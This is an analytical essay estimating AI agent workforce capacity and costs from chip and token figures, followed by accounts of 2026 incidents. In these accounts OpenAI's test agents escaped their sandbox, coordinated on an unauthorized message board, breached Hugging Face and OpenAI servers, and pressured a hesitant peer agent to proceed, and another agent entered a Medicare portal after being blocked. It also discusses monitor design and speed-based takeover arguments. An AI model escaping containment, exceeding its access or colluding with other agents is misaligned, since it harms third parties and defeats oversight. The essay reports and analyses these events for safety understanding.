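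The remaining gap arises because the brain method assumes that a computer needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. By Epoch AI's figures, on tasks it can do, GPT-5 does a day's work with about a twentieth of the operations a brain would use in eight hours. This comparison depends on the figure for the brain, which is very uncertain. If a brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, the brain method gives ten times as many workers.

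In the notes to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same 10¹⁵ figure. They suppose, however, that an advanced model of 2027 needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same skills.

### Trading copies for speed

The number of running copies differs from the 7 million workers because chips can work around the clock and a copy usually writes faster than a person thinks. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough for 26 million copies writing at the speed of human thought, 4.4 million writing 50 tokens a second, or 290,000 writing 750 tokens a second.

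These figures assume that the chips produce the same total amount of text at every speed. In practice, serving each user very fast wastes capacity, because fewer users share each reading of the model's weights. The compute forecast from AI 2027 calculates two extremes for a model with 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 of the specialized chips that it predicts a leading company will have in 2027.

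| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips working together on one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Users sharing those chips | 440 | 10 |
| Data read for each new token per user | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Speed of each copy | 45 tokens/s | 1,350 tokens/s |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total output | 19.8 million tokens/s | 1.35 million tokens/s |

Each fast copy runs 30 times as fast as a slow one, but the chips can run only 1/440 as many fast copies, so they produce about a fifteenth as many tokens in the same time. In the slow setting, one chip reads 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of users' stored context to produce 440 tokens. In the fast setting, a group of ten chips reads the same 5 terabytes of weights to produce ten tokens.

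A company could avoid this loss by spreading the model over many chips while still serving many users. Under the forecast's formula, ten chips serving 440 users would generate 450 tokens a second for each user, ten times the slow setting's speed, with no loss of total output. But the formula leaves out the time the chips spend exchanging partial results, which limited the top speed in Erdil's model of 2024 hardware.

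### 330,000 copies at 57 times human speed

In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its best model at 30 times human thinking speed in March 2027, and 300,000 copies of a better one at about 50 times in September. By October it runs 330,000 copies at 57 times human speed. The scenario assumes that people think at 10 words a second, so each copy thinks at 570 words, or about 760 tokens, a second.

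The scenario's compute forecast has different numbers of copies and speeds for the same periods. Multiplying copies by speed makes the two comparable.

| Date in 2027 | Scenario | Total tokens/s | AI 2027's forecast for that quarter | Total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200,000 copies at 400 tokens/s | 80 million | 300,000 at 230 tokens/s | 69 million |
| September | 300,000 at 667 | 200 million | 500,000 at 360 | 180 million |
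| October | 330,000 at 760 | 251 million | 600,000 at 430 | 258 million |

The totals agree to within about 16 percent, and to within 3 percent for October. The scenario has fewer, faster copies but loses almost no total output. In March, OpenBrain has 4,000 of the specialized chips, which would write 79 million tokens a second in the slow setting of the previous table. The scenario gets the same total with each copy running nine times as fast, which is possible only if the chips exchange results almost instantly. AI 2027 acknowledges that its curves don't fully account for communication between chips, though it considers a large effect unlikely.

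The forecast's headline figure is a million copies at 50 times human speed. Those copies would write 667 million tokens a second, 2.6 times the figure in the forecast's own table for the last quarter of 2027. The table gives quarterly averages, which may explain part of the difference.

The number of chips is one of the forecast's less demanding assumptions. The forecast gives the agents 6 percent of the company's computing power, on 10,000 specialized chips that would cost about $6 billion. Together these chips could read 7.2 million terabytes a second from memory. By March 2026, all the world's AI chips could read 70 million terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and that total has been growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continues, the agents will need less than 1 percent of the world's total memory bandwidth at the end of 2027.

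Other assumptions are harder to defend. The specialized chips did not exist when the forecast came out in April 2025. The forecast assumes an average context of 20,000 tokens per user, while coding sessions can run to several hundred thousand. With 128,000 tokens, each chip in the slow setting would have room for about 69 users instead of 440, and total output would fall to less than a sixth. The AI model also has to shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while improving from the level of an excellent programmer to superintelligence. By the forecast's formula, a 10-trillion-weight model would write only about a quarter fewer tokens on the same chips. The rise in ability matters far more, because without it the copies could not do the work.

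Multiplying 330,000 by 57 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 19 million researchers working around the clock only if the model needs no more tokens than a person for the same work. If it needed as many as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, its 22 trillion tokens a day would equal 2.7 to 27 million people working eight-hour days.

The scenario allows for some of this by counting the 200,000 copies in March as only 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, or four copies per programmer. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate about eight copies per programmer, which would make it 25,000 programmers. The scenario's workforce speeds up progress in algorithms only fourfold, because each extra programmer helps less and experiments still need chips. In September, when the model is better than any human researcher, progress is about 50 times as fast, and a shortage of chips for experiments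 again limits it.

### Chips and tokens in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6. It counted 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025, which together made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 scored about as high on Epoch AI's capabilities index as GPT-5 had in August 2025, so GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks can be used to estimate roughly how many workers the chips could supply.

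| Tokens in each request | Output of all the chips | Human-equivalent workers at GPT-5's token use |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 read, 1,000 written | 20 billion tokens/s | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 read, 1,000 written | 6 billion tokens/s | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 read, 1,000 written | 500 million tokens/s | 5 to 54 million |

These numbers are far higher than the 7 million for OpenAI because they cover many more chips, all running only this model. Longer requests reduce the number of workers 40-fold from the first row to the last, a larger effect than any input had in the October calculation. That calculation did not model the time chips spend reading long contexts, though Epoch AI noted that including it could lower the result. The last row is probably the closest match for agents on long tasks.

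Actual use is much lower. In the same study, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, including those the models read. If all of that use had agents' 25-to-1 ratio of input to output, about 200 million tokens a second would be output, roughly the rate that the October estimate gave for OpenAI alone (19 trillion a day). Ordinary chats have a lower ratio, which would raise the output figure, but the comparison suggests that the October estimate was too high for OpenAI in 2025.

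Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. By the conversion from METR's tasks, that equals 1 to 10 hours of human work a day for each employee. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used 1 million to 5 million output tokens a day, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could not supply the upper end of that range at the longest request length in the table.

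The supply of computing power is growing about 3.4-fold a year. If OpenAI's chips for running models kept pace and tokens per task stayed the same, the October estimate of 7 million workers would have grown to about 24 million a year later. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year and expects a shortage of computing power, especially for agents with long contexts. The evidence for tenfold growth is mixed. Google's total rose from about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025 to about 104 trillion a day (1.2 billion a second) in spring 2026. If both figures cover the same services, that is roughly fourfold growth a year, not much faster than supply.

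### What an hour of agent work costs

Cost may stop customers from adding agents before a company runs out of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 to do an hour of human work, or 1 to 20 percent of what a software engineer costs. At the same token price, one of the 7 million human-equivalent workers would cost about $27 a day, compared with $400 to $800 for the engineer.

These savings leave out failed attempts, checking and the tokens the agent reads. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day, which at $1 to $10 an hour would buy as much agent work as a person would do in 60 to 600 hours. A typical researcher seems unlikely to get that much, so agents probably cost considerably more per useful hour on real research than this calculation implies.

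The cost per hour also rises steeply as tasks approach the limit of what an agent can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divided the cost of attempting a task at an agent's 50 percent time horizon by the time a person would need. He read the costs from a METR chart of how each agent's horizon grows with the money spent on each task. At first, extra spending lengthens the horizon more than in proportion, but then the gains shrink. The hourly cost is lowest where the gains begin to shrink, which Ord calls the sweet spot.

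| Agent or person | Where on its curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |

GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. It fails half the time on two-hour tasks.

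Ord's figures can greatly reduce the estimated number of human-equivalent workers. At $10 per million tokens, $13 buys 1.3 million tokens and $120 buys 12 million. If GPT-5 used those amounts per hour of human work, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would support 1.8 million workers on 45-minute tasks and about 200,000 on two-hour tasks. The second number is below Epoch AI's 90 percent interval. Part of the money probably pays for tokens the agent reads, which would make these worker counts too low. Ord also suspects that METR's chart overstates the costs of OpenAI's models several-fold because it used estimated prices.

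Ord concluded in December 2025 that there was moderate evidence that agents' hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that what is affordable would fall further and further behind METR's time horizons. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reached the opposite conclusion from METR's data. It found that successive leading models had not become more expensive relative to people at the models' 50 percent horizons, and that the longer tasks they completed did not cost relatively more than shorter ones. Limiting spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed the growth in horizons, which still doubled about every three months. Redwood's analysis is a more direct test of the trend across models than Ord's, which used a handful of curves, but it doesn't contradict his finding that a given model gets much more expensive near its limit.

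In a related essay, Ord argued that training models by trial and error mainly teaches them to make good use of longer outputs, which customers pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both can be true, since the newest model may be expensive to run at its full ability even as the cost of matching last year's models falls.

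On open-ended research, agents may get too little done for an hourly cost to mean much. METR compared what people and agents cost on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1 percent gain in speed. They spend most of that time on ideas that fail. METR let six AI models work on an already highly optimized version with budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4 percent. The agents have made only small contributions so far.

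Falling token prices don't necessarily make finished work cheaper, because newer models may use more tokens per task. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to build a price index that adjusts for each model's ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a constant level of ability fell by about 40 percent a year, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent. The prices of individual models barely changed, and the whole decline came from better models being released at similar prices.

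Zhu's data did not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but this is weak evidence that tasks have stayed expensive. Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to all the earlier months. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models in the dataset that Emberson and Roodman used to estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Their estimate follows the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance, while Zhu's index averages over models of all levels, so the two could differ even with perfect data.

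Zhu's per-token index did not fall between January and July 2026. A chip shortage could produce that result, but the uncertainty range for those months includes a fall of 17 percent.

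## Agents against institutions in two incidents of 2026

The number of agents that chips could run matters to the loss-of-control argument only if people can't keep up with those agents. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Australian government have since released enough dates to show how long people took to notice, decide and act.

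### Ten million times or a hundred

Some people who explain AI risk start with a slow-motion film of people beside an arriving train, in which everyone barely moves. They ask the viewer to imagine that a fast AI would see people this way, much like plants or rocks. In the strongest version of the argument, AI systems worldwide act 10 million times faster than people, so they have 10 million years to think in one calendar year.

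The figure of 10 million comes from dividing a computer chip's clock rate, about a billion cycles a second, by the rate at which a brain cell can fire, about 100 times a second. Neither rate measures the speed of thinking. For example, a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second and writes 50 tokens a second for a user goes through 20 million cycles per token. Speeding up a whole brain's worth of computation would also take more energy and give off more heat.

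Many people who accept the argument therefore prefer a figure of about 100. A brain does a huge number of things at once, while a chip has to do more of them in sequence. Even if this slowed the chip by a factor of 100,000, it would still be 100 times as fast as a brain. Someone facing such an opponent would have less than four days to think for every year the opponent had. The film uses an even smaller difference. The photographer seems to have shot it at 1,300 frames a second for playback at 50, which would slow people down only 26 times.

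The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a very capable AI that take in information and act at "roughly 10x-100x human speed". AI 2027's figure of 50 times is in the middle of this range.

Amodei says AI systems were already roughly this fast when he wrote, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. If a page has 500 words, they wrote 25 words a second, which is nearly 40 times as fast as a person who types 40 words a minute but only about four times Epoch AI's estimate of how fast people think. His range therefore describes AI's speed advantage in reading and writing, not in thinking.

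### Waiting for the world

The main objection is that thinking faster doesn't make everything else faster. Cells grow at a fixed rate, parts take time to arrive, and people take time to reply. A plan that needs 20 answers in turn from someone who replies once a day takes 20 days, however quickly the AI thinks in between. A drone that moves 100 times as fast needs about 10,000 times the kinetic energy, which grows with the square of the speed. Amodei makes a similar point about experiments, hardware and existing software, and rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days.

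Defenders of the argument reply that an AI can avoid much of the waiting by working around people. A drone that no longer asks an operator for permission to fire flies no faster, but it saves the time the operator took to answer. Such savings give an advantage to anyone who lets AI systems decide for themselves. An AI that does need people can talk to thousands at once and drop those who don't cooperate. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of its limits over time, but not physical laws.

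The objection is weakest for jobs done entirely on computers, such as breaking into a computer system, because the agent waits only for other software.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well several of the company's models could hack. The agents worked on virtual computers that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find solutions to their test tasks.

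METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The table combines OpenAI's dates with Hugging Face's, which come from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

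| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from a closed environment | A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity |
| July 4 to 8 | Overloaded an internal OpenAI service | OpenAI opened a security incident, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the service |
| July 8 | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI restarted its tests |
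| July 9 | Took the first recorded action of the attack | |
| July 11 | Entered Hugging Face's production systems | |
| July 13 | Turned back to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's servers | OpenAI received a security alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
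| July 21 | | OpenAI announced its involvement |

The clearest sign of a difference in speed comes from early July, when OpenAI took about four days to deal with the overloaded service and the agents had a new way out on the day the company finished. However, the people who made the repair didn't know about the message board or its purpose, so they weren't trying to stop the agents from rebuilding it.

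### Seven hundred agents, 25 actions each

Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions, about 25 for each of the 700 agents. The whole group took about three actions a minute over the four to five days of the attack. A person taking one action a minute for eight hours a day would need 37 days to take as many, so about eight people could have matched the agents in the same time. This comparison probably understates the agents' work, because an agent can write a whole program in one action and the count covers only actions that Hugging Face could recover. It still suggests that the attack depended more on the number of agents than on the speed of each one.

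Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. It also reported Hugging Face's view that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace the failed ones faster. Failures did little to hold the agents back, since an attempt to get into a system either works or doesn't, and nobody has to review it. If one action in 5,000 opened a way forward, an agent that gave up after 25 actions would have had a 0.5 percent chance of finding one, while 17,613 independent actions would have had a 97 percent chance. The message board also let each agent use what the others found.

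The group didn't always work well together. Some agents wrote that others were blocking their work, and some refused to take part. But they could settle a question quickly. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it doubted it had permission, then went ahead when another agent told it to and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The number of agents also made the attack easier for Hugging Face to recognize. Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, told a conference in Helsinki that its security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, he says the team could soon tell that this was no ordinary attack by a person. The team then tried to analyze the attack with closed AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, and it had to switch to an open model.

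Hugging Face took about two days after the intrusion to notice it, decide what to do and cut off access. The agents moved faster, going from control of one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI took longer to stop its own agents than Hugging Face took to shut them out. The security alert of July 19 came eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI began stopping the tests that same day. Judging by these dates alone, almost all of the delay was in noticing the intrusion.

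But a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, at least seven weeks before the alert. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company let the evaluation continue. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or realize what the messages between agents meant. For seven weeks nobody with the authority to stop the agents did so, partly because the information had not reached the right people. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals should have led to an earlier response.

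When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI was affected. According to Willison, OpenAI learned the answer only four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attackers had used them.

In the meantime, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

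Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings in May and the alert on July 19. California's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment without enough supervision (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). The lawsuit could reveal more about who knew what in May.

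### Would slower agents have changed the outcome?

The agents took about two and a half days to get from their first recorded action to Hugging Face's production systems. At a tenth of the speed, they would have got there in early August instead of on July 11. The delay would have helped only if something other than the agents' activity had alerted OpenAI first, because the July 19 alert was a reaction to that activity and would probably have come later too.

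Monitoring would have made a bigger difference. OpenAI used AI models to monitor its agents' reasoning in many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it hadn't turned these monitors on for the hacking tests. It had also left out the instructions and controls that its public products have. In a later experiment, a model given the same kind of test with the public ChatGPT set-up was more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it.

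On October 29, OpenAI published the results of replaying the recorded activity with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Under a new OpenAI rule, people who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they had taken the full 30 minutes, the agents would have been stopped about an hour after escaping. The agents would have had to work about 30 times as fast to breach Hugging Face before then.

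That result may be too favorable. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of it. OpenAI also improved its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior when it reviewed the incident, so they may do worse on behavior they haven't seen before. The calculation also assumes that the person who gets the alert takes it seriously, and the response failed at that step in May.

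Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. OpenAI then paused this type of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

The new system is fast because most of the detection is automated. Diario TI describes four layers. Small programs scan the model's internal activity for warning signs, and an AI reviewer reads the recent reasoning and actions of any agent they flag, along with a random 5 percent of the rest. An investigating agent then studies the full record of suspicious cases. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares this record with network logs before the system decides whether to alert a person. OpenAI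 eventually wants the system to shut down agents in severe cases without a human decision. This supports the objection to the loss-of-control argument, which is that AI can also speed up the detection of risks.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident began when OpenAI asked an agent to collect information on public spending on medicines. After one health agency's website blocked its access to some data, the agent got into the Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files. The files contained combined statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

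Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, when the agent got in, to September 10, when OpenAI told the government. It was already June 19 in Australia by then, so the gap is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a more detailed timeline, based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on November 23.

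| Period, Australian time | Length | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's access on June 19 to OpenAI's internal record of it by August 12 | 54 days | OpenAI noticing |
| Internal record to email on September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI deciding what to report |
| Email to the agency's first reading of it on September 11 | 1.5 days | Agency noticing |
| First reading to confirming the flaw and agreeing to take the portal offline on September 15 | about 4 days | Agency deciding |
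| Agreement to portal offline at 6 p.m. | less than a day | Agency acting |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 89 days, and acting again took the least time.

The agent's speed can't explain why OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in. Information Age places the break-in between four and five in the morning. If it took an hour, an agent 100 times slower would have needed about four days, and OpenAI would still have noticed seven weeks after it finished. The number of agents can't explain the delay either, since only one got into the portal.

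The scale of OpenAI's operations made the break-in harder to notice. The company found it only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. A person checking one run a second, nonstop, would need almost 32 years to get through a billion. Automated monitors could have checked this agent while it worked.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, but the company didn't tell the Australian government for another 29 days. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.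 The investigation may well have needed four weeks, but OpenAI could have warned the government about the server flaw before the investigation was complete. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, before the government knew about the incident.

The agency took its portal offline five and a half days after OpenAI emailed it about the flaw. OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 on a Thursday morning to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff first read it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and began to check the flaw on Monday. The weekend took up more than half of the four days between reading the email and taking the portal offline.

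The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived. By then the agency had classed it as low impact. Its security chief planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without the agency's consent.

This delay did not affect what the OpenAI agent did, because its break-in was almost three months old, but it left the flaw open to anyone else who found it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is even roughly right, an attacker who learned of the flaw when the agency did could have used it long before the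 portal went offline, and possibly before anyone opened the email.

### Deadlines for reporting

In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models live during testing, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he credits the monitoring with allowing the company to report another improper access, to a crime research database in New South Wales, within 48 hours. It isn't clear whether the 48 hours began with the access or with the alarm, but either would be a large improvement on June.

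On September 16, OpenAI also published rules for disclosing its models' misbehavior, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare incident. News reports at the time described deadlines of six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents that affect another organization go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI promises a first notice as soon as possible but sets no fixed deadline.

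On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one is to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and another covers a possible criminal offense of failing to prevent them. The government has not published the review's findings or said how long companies will have to report. A short deadline could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI spent investigating the Medicare break-in, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in.
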